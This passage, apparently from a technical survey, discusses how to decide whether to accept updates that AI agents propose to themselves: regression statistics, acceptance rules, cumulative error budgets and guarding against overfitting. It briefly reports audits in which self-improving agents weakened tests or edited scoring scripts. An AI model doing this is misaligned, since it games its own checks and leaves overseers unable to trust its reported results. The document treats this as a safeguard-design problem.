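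More runs make sense when a team can't easily add cases. Wang (2025) finds in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, a paired comparison with one run per task needs a gap of about 8 points to be significant. Averaging over many runs reduces that to between 2 and 4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point difference on their 500 tasks takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

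Finding out whether the candidate has become less reliable on an individual protected case takes more runs of that case, because results on other cases can't show it. The 3/n rule applies here too, so if the candidate passes one case 30 times in a row, its failure rate on that case is probably below 10%.

A team can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, if it sets the stopping limits beforehand. Bhardwaj describes such a sequential test for telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one. By the paper's formula, the test takes an average of about 54 runs at either success rate, around half as many as a fixed-size test. The paper's figures are 52 runs at 90% and 34 at 80%, but the figure of 34 doesn't follow from the formula.

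Suppose the online shop can afford 4,000 runs to test an update to its agent. It could divide them like this:

| Use | Runs |
|---|---|
| All 500 cases, once on each version | 1,000 |
| The 70 grave cases, 30 more times on the candidate | 2,100 |
| Up to 45 apparent breaks, ten more times on each version | 900 |

The team should judge the apparent breaks only by the new runs, because it selected those cases for having failed. These reruns remove false alarms, but they don't find cases that became less reliable but happened to pass the first time. Over half the budget goes to 70 cases because one wrong payment could cost the shop more than many ordinary failures.

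## Deciding whether to accept an update

After counting an update's fixes and breaks, a team needs an acceptance rule to decide whether to adopt it. Suppose the changes in the 1,000-task example are all real, so the candidate fixed 90 of the 200 tasks that used to fail and broke 40 of the 800 that used to pass. Whether the team should adopt this update depends on the rule.

| Rule | Accepts an update if | Calculation | Decision |
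|---|---|---|---|
| Higher total score | It passes more tasks than the old version | 850 against 800 | Accept |
| Weighted | Fixes outnumber breaks times a weight w | 90 against 40 × w | Accept if w is below 2.25 |
| Cap | It breaks at most 2% of the tasks that used to pass | 40 against a limit of 16 | Reject |
| No new errors | It breaks nothing | 40 against a limit of 0 | Reject |

The weighted rule is the same as the total-score rule when the weight is 1, and it gets stricter as the weight rises. At a weight of 200 or more, it rejects any update that breaks even one task, because there are only 200 failing tasks to fix.

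A cap on newly broken tasks doesn't let fixes make up for new errors. A cap of 16 rejects an update that breaks 17 tasks and fixes all 200 that were failing, and on its own it accepts one that breaks 16 and fixes none. A team that uses a cap therefore also needs a rule that requires some improvement.

The strictest rule is hard to use with agents, because even an unchanged agent can by chance fail tasks it passed before. Allowing two attempts at each task, as HarnessX does, removes some of these false alarms.

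### Systems that select on the score

Several well-known self-improving systems use the loosest kind of rule. They build on the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that changes its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected long-term success. Such proofs are impractical for a real agent, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses test results instead. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps the resulting versions in an archive. When choosing which versions to modify further, it favours those with high benchmark scores and few descendants so far.

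A high score doesn't always mean that a version will lead to better ones. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a version by dividing the number of tests that it and its descendants have passed by the number they have taken. If a version passes 40 of 100 tests and its two descendants pass 60 of 100 and 70 of 100, its score is 170/300, or 57%. On two coding benchmarks, this score had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with a version's long-run potential for improvement, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that earlier systems used.

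Neither system counts negative flips. Each would rank a version with 850 passes above one with 800, whether the update had broken no tasks or 150. Ignoring them does less harm during a search than after deployment, because the archive still holds the older versions. But when someone deploys the winning version, its users get all of its regressions at once.

### AgentDevel

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, treats each update as a software release. The process keeps one official version of the agent and goes through the same loop each time:

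1. The current agent attempts a set of development tasks, and the system records every step.
2. Ordinary code grades the results where it can. A language model describes what went wrong in each failure, such as a missing step or an invalid tool argument, without seeing the agent's prompt or code.
3. The system writes and runs scripts that count the failures of each kind and pick out examples.
4. From this report it produces a single candidate, with a statement of which failures the change is meant to fix.
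5. The candidate attempts the same tasks, and the acceptance rule compares the two versions case by case.

The rule treats breaks as the main danger and fixes as evidence of benefit. It also checks that most of the fixes are for failures the change was meant to address. It sets no thresholds, so each team has to choose its own.

In a run on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the rule accepted eight candidates and rejected three. One of those rejected, the third candidate, fixed 42 tasks, more than any other, but broke 28, or 4.0% of those that had passed before. No accepted candidate broke more than 0.7%. Only 41% of the third candidate's fixes matched its stated target, compared with at least 74% for every accepted candidate.

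A total-score rule would have changed only this decision. The other two rejected candidates broke more tasks than they fixed (15 against 9, and 3 against 2), so it would have rejected them too. The break rates of the accepted updates are very low for an agent, given how much the results of unchanged coding agents vary between runs. StableToolBench was designed to give reproducible results, which may explain the low rates.

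To find out what the rule contributed, Zhang removed it in a separate experiment on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The break rate rose from 3.1% to 14.8%, and the score on held-out tasks rose from 34.2% to 35.0%. So the rule seems to have prevented most of the breaks while lowering the score by less than one point. That drop is too small to measure reliably here, because the paper elsewhere reports a score of 35.5% for the full system on the same benchmark, 1.3 points higher than in this experiment.

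The published totals are also inconsistent. With the rule, the agent had 214 fixes and 18 breaks, a net gain of 196. Without it, the agent had 230 fixes and 95 breaks, a net gain of 135. Both runs started from the same agent and the same development tasks, so the run with the rule should have finished with the higher score on those tasks. Instead, it scored 78.5%, and the run without the rule scored 81.0%. Some of these figures must follow a definition that the paper doesn't give. It is still plausible that the break rate rose when nothing blocked bad updates, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

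Another version of the experiment kept the rule but let the language model that described the failures see the agent's prompt and code. The break rate more than doubled, to 6.7%. The score on the development tasks rose to 83.5%, but the held-out score fell to 32.5%, which suggests that the updates overfit the development tasks.

Even the full AgentDevel system risks overfitting, because it tests each candidate on the tasks that prompted the change. The final WebArena agent passed 78.5% of its development tasks but only 34.2% of the held-out ones. An acceptance rule based only on development tasks doesn't test whether a fix works on other tasks or whether the update has broken any of them.

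### The Self-Healing Harness

AgentDevel improves an agent by running it repeatedly on a fixed set of development tasks. Tayebati and colleagues' Self-Healing Harness makes decisions while the agent is working. When the agent's scores stall or fall during a session and a second check confirms a failure, the harness notifies the agent, which writes a new rule for its own behaviour. The rule is provisional until it passes an admission test.

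The test replays up to three saved sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, with the new rule in force. Judges score each session from 0 to 1 on several metrics, including task completion and the correct use of tools. The system keeps the rule only if

- the metric it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions, and
- no metric falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

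The second condition takes priority. For example, the system rejects a rule that raises task completion in a failed session from 0.3 to 0.8 but lowers correct tool use in a protected session from 0.9 to 0.8.

Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system rejected 1,062 of them. It based 383 of these rejections on replayed sessions. In 211 of those (55%), the rule improved the failing case that prompted it but harmed a protected case. The other 172 rules didn't improve anything.

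The 55% is a share of the replay-based rejections, so it doesn't mean that most self-updates do harm. A more useful figure also counts the 420 rules that passed a replay test. With those included, 631 rules improved on the failure that prompted them, and a third of the 631 (211) harmed a protected case. An agent that kept every rule that helped with its latest problem would have adopted all 631.

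Two weaknesses in the test bias this estimate in opposite directions. The test can miss harm because it replays at most two protected cases, and the system doesn't choose them for their relevance to the new rule. If an update breaks 5% of what used to work, as in the running example, two randomly chosen cases will include a broken one only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²).

The test can also reject a harmless rule, because the agent's results vary and a drop of 0.05 on any metric is enough for rejection. Five sessions with four metrics each give 20 chances for a false alarm. If each independently had a 2% chance of a random drop that large, the test would reject a harmless rule about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same decision. But some of the drops were too large to dismiss easily, including one of 0.60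 in task completion.

On the command-line tasks, where the system could only wait to see whether the original failure returned, it rejected no rules at all.

### Self-Harness

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of tasks to decide whether to accept an update. The agent sees records of its failures on the first set and proposes several small edits to its own harness. It never sees the second set. The system accepts an edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

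The hidden set gives some protection against edits that work only on the tasks the agent has studied. The rule also rejects an edit that gains ten passes on one set and loses one on the other, even though the total rises.

However, it compares totals, so it can still miss breaks within a set. Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the running example consist of two sets of 500:

| | Fixed | Broken | Change in passes |
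|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent has studied | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| Hidden tasks | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The rule accepts this candidate even though it breaks 30 hidden tasks and brings no net gain there.

The rule can also, by chance, accept an edit that has no real effect. Each set's score is then about as likely to rise as to fall, so the chance that neither falls is at least one in four. It is still about that high if we exclude cases where both scores stay the same. When the agent proposes several edits at once, the chance of accepting at least one useless edit is higher still. The system runs each task twice, which makes random changes smaller but doesn't solve the problem, because the rule has no minimum gain.

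Self-Harness improved the scores on both sets in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The rule makes this likely because it rejects any edit that lowers either score. The hidden set is therefore no longer an independent test. Some gains are far too large for this selection to explain. GLM-5 went from 41.1% to 77.8% on the hidden tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use. The same model gained much less on the hidden tasks of a bug-fixing benchmark, going from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts.

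When several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them, and the published procedure adopts the merged version without applying the acceptance rule to it. Two edits that are harmless separately could therefore cause a regression together, and the next round would start from the worse version. Zhang and colleagues say that higher-stakes changes need a stronger test than the pass rate alone.

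### The Two-Gate condition

Cai and colleagues ask how much an agent must improve on failed tasks to make up for possible losses elsewhere. Their answer starts from the formula that splits the change in average score into two parts. With Z as the old agent's failure rate,

gain = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on previously successful tasks)

Here L is the contribution of the failed tasks, which equals Z times the average change on those tasks. In the running example, L = 0.2 × 90/200 = 0.09.

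The second part may be negative, and the derivation limits how negative it can be. Let D be the average size of the changes on previously successful tasks, counting rises and falls alike as positive amounts. The average change can't be lower than −D, which would happen only if every change were a fall. If the team accepts only updates for which D is at most some limit δ, then

gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

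The average score is certain to rise if L is greater than (1 − Z) × δ. In the running example, D is 40/800, or 0.05. Setting δ to that value gives

gain ≥ 0.09 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.05

The guarantee equals the actual gain here because every change on the previously successful tasks was a loss. If some of those tasks had become more reliable, the guarantee would be lower than the actual gain, because D counts improvements as possible losses. Cai and colleagues also give a version that counts only decreases in reliability.

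"Two-Gate" is named for its two thresholds, a minimum for L and a maximum for D. The rule's strictness depends on the limit δ that a team chooses. With a δ of 0.02, it works like the 2% cap and rejects the candidate. Raising δ to 0.05 lets it accept an update that breaks 5% of what used to work, and the condition would still guarantee a gain with a δ as high as 0.11.

The rule limits the average change across all previously successful tasks, but a single group of users can see a much larger change. If a group accounts for a share w of those tasks, the average change within that group can be as large as δ/w. The payroll staff in the earlier example rely on 80 of the 800 tasks, so w is 0.1 and their limit is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The rule would therefore accept candidate B, which broke half of their tasks and nobody else's. A group that relies on only 40 tasks could lose all of them.

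Cai and colleagues describe a stricter limit that protects every group above a chosen size without requiring the team to name the groups. It applies δ to the worst-affected share of tasks instead of to all of them. Protecting every group with at least 10% of the tasks may require about ten times as many test cases for the same precision.

### How estimation error reduces the margin

A team knows L, Z and D only from a sample of tasks, so each estimate may be wrong. The rule allows for the worst combination of errors:

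guaranteed gain = L − (error in L) − (1 − Z + error in Z) × (δ + error in D)

In the full rule, the first term is the minimum the team has set for L. Using the example's 0.09, with the same error in all three estimates, the guaranteed gain falls quickly:

| Possible error in each estimate | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points |
| 1 point | 3.1 points |
| 2 points | 1.3 points |
| 3 points | −0.6 points, so the rule rejects the update |

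Real errors would be larger than this under the paper's general formulas. Suppose the team allows each estimate a 5% chance of falling outside its error limit, and uses 1,000 tasks to estimate the failure rate and 200 failed tasks to estimate the improvement. The possible error in L is then about 0.09, even if the team knows each task's success rate exactly. Subtracting that error leaves no improvement, so the rule would reject the candidate even without any losses.

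McNemar's test on the same counts gave strong evidence that the net gain was real. The formulas are more conservative because they hold for any pattern of results and add up the worst case for each estimate separately. A team could keep the reasoning behind the condition but use a paired test, which needs far fewer cases.

### What strictness costs

A strict rule will sometimes reject a good update. Cai and colleagues tested theirs on 288 proposed changes to an agent that writes data-analysis code. Using 48 validation tasks for each group of proposals, the rule accepted two changes. When the researchers tested the changes on separate tasks, with three new runs of each, 26% to 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had produced them.

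Some of those would have met the target by luck, and the target was loose. It required a contribution of 0.05 from failed tasks but allowed an average change of 0.50 on successful ones, so meeting it didn't guarantee an overall gain. The rule also rejected at least one real improvement. That change's estimated contribution during validation was 0.146, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038, below the required 0.05. Further runs showed that the change raised the average score on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points. With more validation cases, the rule would probably have accepted it.

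*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compares free and controlled updates to the same simple coding agent, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the free version, another model rewrote the whole harness at once, and the result was accepted without a test. In the controlled version, the model rewrote one part at a time, and each change had to pass a validation step and stay within a token limit.

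| | Free rewrite | Controlled updates |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks solved with the original model | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |
| Held-out tasks solved with a stronger model | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Tokens per task with the original model | 451,600 | 46,700 |
| Test runs used while developing the update | 24 | 100 |

With the original model, the two versions differed by only one task, so the experiment provides no evidence that control reduced ability much. With the stronger model, the controlled version solved three more tasks, which could also be chance. The difference in running costs is much clearer. The free rewrite had raised the limit on an agent's steps from 12 to 28 and kept all the old file contents in the agent's context, so every later step became more expensive.

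Those savings can't be attributed to the acceptance test alone, because the controlled version also had the token limit and the part-by-part approach, and the experiment didn't test them separately. The test rejected only one of the four changes, an increase in the step limit from 12 to 18. That change improved results on the development tasks but worsened them on the eight validation tasks and exceeded the token limit.

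The comparison also does not show how many regressions the test prevented, because the original agent solved only two of the 40 held-out tasks and so had few successes to lose. The drawbacks of a strict test could be different for an agent that already works well, since most of the possible changes in its results are losses.

Testing also takes money and time. With the Self-Healing Harness, total spending was 1.72 times as high as with the unmodified agent, and the work took between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait while the system scored each turn. These figures cover the whole system, including writing new rules. The researchers didn't run a version that adopted every rule immediately, so it is unknown how much money and time the admission test alone takes, or how much it helps.

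Rejecting an update often only delays the improvement. After AgentDevel rejected the candidate with 42 fixes and 28 breaks, the next one had 25 fixes and 3 breaks. The six candidates it accepted after that rejection had 74 fixes and 16 breaks in total. Zhang doesn't report how many of the original 42 tasks were among those fixes, but the agent found other ways to improve. Wrongly accepting an update can do harm until someone notices, while wrongly rejecting one loses whatever the agent would have gained before its next attempt. This favours strictness when updates are proposed often and are easy to produce. The case for strictness is weaker when the current agent is doing serious harm that the update would stop.

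### Who sets the rule, and when

For the 1,000-task candidate, two of the four rules reject the update, one accepts it, and the fourth could do either, depending on a weight. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore determine whether the update is accepted.

The people who would bear the losses should have the most say in the limits, as they should in the severity weights. The engineers know what the tests can measure and how many cases a given limit would require. Before the candidate update exists, the two groups should together write down the test suite, the limits, the number of runs and what happens if the result is inconclusive. A named person may still need the power to override the rule in an emergency, and should record the reason for doing so.

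The agent should have no say in whether an update is accepted. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests or edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change. They recommend keeping the tests, grading code and logs where the agent can't write to them, and never letting an update widen the agent's permissions.

Medical device regulation offers a precedent. Normally, a manufacturer must seek approval again before making a significant change to an approved device. In the United States, a manufacturer of a device that uses AI can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. According to the law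 firm Knobbe Martens, these methods include acceptance criteria set in advance. The manufacturer must also use the device's labelling to tell users about the plan and the changes made under it.

Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. A change that isn't in the plan or can't meet the criteria does require one, according to Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm. The guidance isn't binding, though it rests on a provision of US law. The approach is also spreading. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a document on such plans for medical software, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

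The engineering company StarFish Medical describes an FDA example in which software monitors intensive care patients and raises an alarm when someone's condition becomes unstable. The update plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a non-inferiority margin. Fewer false alarms can't make up for a drop in detection beyond that margin, as they could under a rule based on a total score.

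The precedent only partly fits self-updating agents, because a manufacturer knows roughly what it intends to change, whereas an agent may propose something nobody expected. A team can still list the kinds of change it will allow. For example, an online shop might let its agent edit the wording of its refund instructions automatically if the edit passes the tests, but send any change to the refund limit to a manager. Anything not on the list would go to a person by default.

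### A rule in layers

Requiring an update to meet several conditions is safer than relying on one, because no single rule handles a rare disaster, a loss to one group and a small general decline equally well.

1. **A limit on what the agent may change.** A person reviews any candidate that touches the agent's permissions, tests, judges or logs. The later conditions rely on these, and a candidate that has weakened a test could pass everything else.

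2. **No confirmed breaks on the gravest cases.** The team runs these cases many times, because a single pass says little about how reliable the agent is. This condition comes before any average, since no number of better summaries makes up for paying the wrong person.

3. **A limit on losses for each group that relies on the agent.** An overall limit of 5% can hide the loss of half the payroll tasks. Where a group has too few cases for a statistical test, the team can set a maximum number of confirmed breaks and have someone read each one.

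4. **A limit on losses across all the work that used to succeed.** The upper end of the confidence interval must be below the limit, so that a small or noisy test can't count as proof of safety. This catches breaks that are spread too thinly to show up in any one group.

5. **A real gain on tasks the agent hasn't seen.** The fixes must outweigh the breaks, with each break counting for more than one fix. Every update gives users something new to learn and may contain faults that the suite can't detect, so an update that merely does no measurable harm isn't worth adopting.

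6. **The old version stays if the evidence is inconclusive.** People already know many of its faults and have found ways around them. The team can run more tests if it planned for them in advance, or wait for the agent's next proposal.

The limits should depend on the work. With a 2% limit in the fourth layer, the 1,000-task candidate fails, because the upper end of the loss was 3.4 points when its 800 protected tasks were rerun. With a 4% limit, it passes that layer, and the decision then depends on the payroll tasks, the most serious cases and the weight given to each break. For an agent that only drafts text for someone to edit, the first, fifth and sixth layers may be enough, because the editor will see most new errors before they do harm.

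## Keeping the test reliable over many updates

An acceptance rule that works well for one update can let an agent get worse over a hundred. Small losses add up, edits conflict, and every extra test is another chance to accept a bad update by mistake. The agent also gradually adapts to the test suite, while users' tasks become less like the ones in it.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose each update breaks 1% of the original cases that still work, and no later update repairs any of them. After 50 updates, the share that survives is

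0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

or about 60%. Every one of those updates would meet a 2% limit on breaks. An agent that updates itself nightly would get through all 50 in about seven weeks.

Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep". A new drug can be approved by passing a non-inferiority test against an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the latest, each can be slightly worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

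Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Every update could pass, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 accepted updates would lower both by 12.5 points. When the rule compared each version only with the last accepted one, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

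Comparing updates only with the first version can also fail, because even a poor version can still beat the original. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, and the rule that used only the original as its reference did about as badly as accepting everything. The policies that controlled bio-creep required each new version to be acceptable when compared with every version accepted before it.

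Running every earlier version of an agent would take a lot of compute, but a team can keep one early version as a fixed reference and test each update against both that and the last version. Suppose the team allows a 2% loss since the last version and a 5% loss since the reference. Five updates that each break 1% of the cases that still work would pass, for a total loss of 4.9%. A sixth would bring the total to 5.9% and fail, so the agent would have to repair some of the old cases before it could break another 1%.

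A fixed reference version doesn't protect abilities that the agent gained later. Someone who started relying on the agent last month is used to how it behaved then, so the team could add a new reference version every few months.

### Rules that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the online shop's agent writes the rule "never issue a refund without an order number" and later adds "don't ask an upset customer for more information". Each rule is reasonable and might pass every test, but together they prevent an upset customer who forgot the order number from getting a refund.

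The Self-Healing Harness tests each proposed rule by replaying at most five sessions with all the accepted rules in force. It can therefore detect a conflict like this only if one of those sessions involves both rules. Testing every pair separately isn't practical, because 70 rules form 2,415 pairs. Tayebati and colleagues therefore added a re-test that replays every stored session with all the current rules in force. The re-test fails if any session's score falls by 0.05 or more on any metric, even if other scores improve.

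The re-test did not prevent an apparent decline in one run. On AppWorld with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. The agent's advantage over an unmodified copy disappeared:

| Quarter of the tasks | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

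Every rule had passed its own test. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or the growing collection may have distracted the model, which by the end was reading 2.5 times as much text per turn as the unmodified copy. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why the re-test would have missed such a decline. The test replays only sessions that once contained a failure, and it checks for a large drop in a single session. A replay also may not reproduce what the agent retrieves from a crowded rule collection during live work.

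The evidence for the decline is fairly weak. The trend had a p-value of 0.022, but it came from one of five runs examined this way, and chance alone would produce at least one trend that strong in five runs about 10% of the time. With a different model on the same benchmark, the number of rules grew from 10 to 47 and the agent kept its advantage in every quarter.

Running a random sample of ordinary tasks once with all the rules and once with none would detect a slow decline better, because small losses spread over many tasks show up in an average. If the agent changes only its rules, this is the same as comparing it with a fixed early version.

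### An error budget for the whole run

Suppose an agent proposes 50 useless updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

and on average 2.5 of them will pass. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5%, a team can treat the 5% as a budget for the whole run and allow each of the 50 tests 0.1%. The tests don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

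Showing that an update breaks fewer than 1% of cases takes 299 test cases with no new errors at the 5% significance level and 688 at the 0.1% level. The second level is 50 times stricter but needs only about 2.3 times as many cases.

Cai and colleagues use such a budget to prove that the gains from accepted updates add up. Their rule can make a mistake by accepting an update whose true gain is smaller than its guaranteed gain. If the chances of this mistake, summed over all the attempts, come to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β

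final average score − starting average score ≥ sum of the guaranteed gains of the accepted updates

For example, with β at 5% and three accepted updates guaranteed to gain 2, 1 and 3 points, the team can be 95% confident that the agent has improved by at least 6 points. Later updates may depend on earlier ones. The theorem does need several other things to hold:

- The team plans a fixed number of attempts and divides the budget among them in advance.
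- The scoring method stays the same, including the settings of any model that acts as judge.
- The mix of user tasks stays the same and doesn't depend on which version is in use.
- The test tasks represent that mix, and the agent didn't use them to write the update.
- Both versions run the test tasks afresh each time.

The theorem covers only the average score, so limits for each group and a fixed reference version are still necessary.

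A self-updating agent may also keep updating indefinitely. If the team divides one budget among more and more tests, each share eventually becomes too small for any update to pass. In their simulations of medical software, Feng and colleagues instead limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time steps. Each test uses part of this budget from when it starts until it leaves the window. Updates can then continue indefinitely, but the total number of bad approvals is no longer limited. Over 150 steps, the same rule would allow about two on average.

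### When updates start to fit the suite

An agent can adapt to a test suite without seeing any of its cases, because accepting only the edits that raise the score favors edits that happen to suit those cases. Suppose the agent proposes 20 edits that have no real value. Each edit changes the result on 25 cases, and each change is as likely to be a fix as a break. A rule that accepts any rise in the score will accept about ten of these edits, with an average gain of about four cases each. The agent will then pass about 40 more cases in the suite, but users will see no improvement.

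Two remedies from 2015 limit how much each answer reveals about the hidden test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a "reusable holdout", which compares a candidate's score on data the developer can see with its score on hidden data. If the two scores are within a threshold of each other, the developer gets the visible-data score, which reveals very little about the hidden data. Otherwise, the developer gets the hidden-data score with random noise added. Each noisy score counts toward a limit, and the system stops answering once the limit is reached. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin.

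Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, go further by revealing only whether an update passed. They model the developer's possible choices as a tree that branches after each decision. Over ten decisions, the tree can contain 1,023 candidates, and a simple correction divides the error budget among all of them, including those the developer never proposes.

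With this correction, the number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Fifty accept-or-reject decisions can lead to about 10¹⁵ candidates. To show that an update breaks under 1% of cases, a team that reuses one suite throughout would need about 3,750 cases, with none broken. Using a fresh suite of 688 cases for each of the 50 updates would take 34,400. But few teams can grade even 3,750 cases, and the guarantee fails if the agent learns anything beyond "accepted" or "rejected", such as which cases it broke.

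Feng and colleagues make the simple correction less strict in two ways. When an update passes, they reassign its share of the error budget to later tests. They also account for the correlation between tests, since successive versions usually give similar results. In their experiments, these methods accepted substantially more good updates than the simple correction while still controlling errors.

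### Five runs of Regimes

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) tested a self-improvement system that edits an agent for answering questions about long chat histories. Each of five runs drew 50 questions for the system to learn from and 100 held-out questions from the 500-question benchmark LongMemEval-S. An edit first had to reduce the type of failure it targeted on the learning questions without lowering the overall score on them. It then could not lower the score on the held-out questions.

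| Run | Edits proposed | Edits accepted | Held-out score before | Held-out score after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 6 | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 |

Only the gains in runs 1 and 4 are individually statistically significant, and only run 4's remains significant after correcting for testing five runs. The held-out questions were also used to decide which edits to keep, so the final scores are probably somewhat too high. Nakajima recommends testing the finished agent on a third set of questions not used in any decision.

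The held-out test rejected only two of 44 proposed edits, according to the published counts, although the abstract says it rejected many overfitted ones. Another 27 edits failed on the learning questions, and one failed a basic code check. The held-out questions did reveal overfitting in an earlier run, where a gain of 18 points on the learning questions shrank to 4 points on the held-out ones.

A lenient rule can accept edits that add little, as happened in Run 5. Nakajima reports held-out gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points for its five accepted prompt edits, and blames the rule for accepting any edit that didn't lower the score. The agent's score varies by about 2 to 4 points between runs, so a useless edit could easily pass.

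Nakajima describes each gain as a comparison with the version just before the edit, but the figures look more like comparisons with the starting agent. The last edit's seven fixes and six breaks exactly match the final agent's comparison with the starting one, and run 4 has the same kind of match. If the gains were measured against the starting agent, the fourth edit wiped out a nine-point gain and passed because the result was no worse than the original, which can happen when the first version is the only reference.

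Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping once new edits no longer add fixes. These rules might have ended run 5 at its nine-point peak, but nobody has tested them yet.

A team can watch for the same problem by keeping a sealed set of cases and running it only a few times a year, without giving the agent the results. If the agent keeps improving on the regular suite but not on the sealed set, the suite needs new cases.

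### Why a safe rule eventually stops accepting updates

A strict rule can also stop progress altogether. Under the Two-Gate condition, an update's gain on failed tasks must exceed (1 − Z) × δ plus an allowance for estimation error, where Z is the failure rate and δ the limit on changes to previously successful tasks. If J is the agent's average score, that gain can't be larger than 1 − J, the distance to a perfect score. An update can therefore pass only if

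1 − J > (1 − Z) × δ + estimation error

which rearranges to a ceiling on the current agent's score:

J < 1 − (1 − Z) × δ − estimation error

Suppose the agent passes 93% of its tasks, δ is 0.05 and the estimation error is 0.03. The ceiling is

1 − 0.93 × 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.924

The agent is already above it, so the rule would reject even an update that fixed every remaining failure and broke nothing. That update would gain 7 points, but the rule would subtract 7.65, of which 4.65 is for losses that might have happened and 3 is for estimation error.

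Cai and colleagues therefore propose an alternative rule that subtracts the candidate's actual losses in the test. The perfect update has no losses, so its guaranteed gain is 7 − 3 = 4 points and the rule accepts it. The rule still caps the measured loss. Given the same data and limits, it accepts every update that the Two-Gate condition accepts, and the theorem about accumulating gains also applies to it. There seems to be little reason to prefer the original rule for an agent that already does well.

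Estimation error still limits progress under the alternative rule. As the agent approaches a perfect score, the possible gains shrink and the test has to become more precise. In the paper's example, when the remaining gap halves, the test uses roughly four times as many tasks and four times as many runs per task, or 16 times as many runs in total. These amounts are sufficient but may not be necessary. Cai and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any reliable test needs at least about twice as many runs when the gap halves.

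An agent can also stall because it has run out of good proposals. Cai and colleagues construct two agents that are identical through a successful first update. One then finds another improvement and the other never does, so testing the first update couldn't have shown which agent would stall. To find out why a real agent has stalled, a team can run extra tests on the rejected proposals. If many are good, more test cases would help. If almost none are, the team should change how the agent generates its updates.

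### When tasks change and the data goes out of date

The suite represents users' tasks only at the time the team collected them. Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to a changing mix of tasks by subtracting the amount of change at each step from the guaranteed gain. A team can estimate that amount by sorting tasks into categories and taking half the sum of the differences in their shares:

| | Orders | Refunds | Account changes |
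|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| This month's requests | 40% | 40% | 20% |

change in the mix = ½ × (10 + 10 + 0) = 10 percentage points

Subtracting 10 points would cancel the guaranteed gains of most updates. The correction is this large because it allows for the worst case, where the agent always succeeded on the tasks that disappeared and always fails on their replacements. The estimate can also be too small, because tasks may change within a category. For example, refund requests might stay at 30% of tasks while the purchases become more complicated.

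Sometimes the update itself changes the tasks an agent receives. Once an agent handles simple invoices well, people may start giving it difficult ones, and a test on last month's invoices can't show how well it will handle them. Cai and colleagues' method can correct for this only if the team can limit the size of this change in use before adopting the update, which is hard to do for a new ability.

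Adopting an update makes the stored results out of date, even if users' tasks stay the same. After the team adopts the candidate tested on 1,000 tasks, the 90 tasks it fixed now work and the 40 it broke now fail. If the team keeps the old labels, the next update could break all 90 without breaking any of the 800 tasks on the team's protected list.

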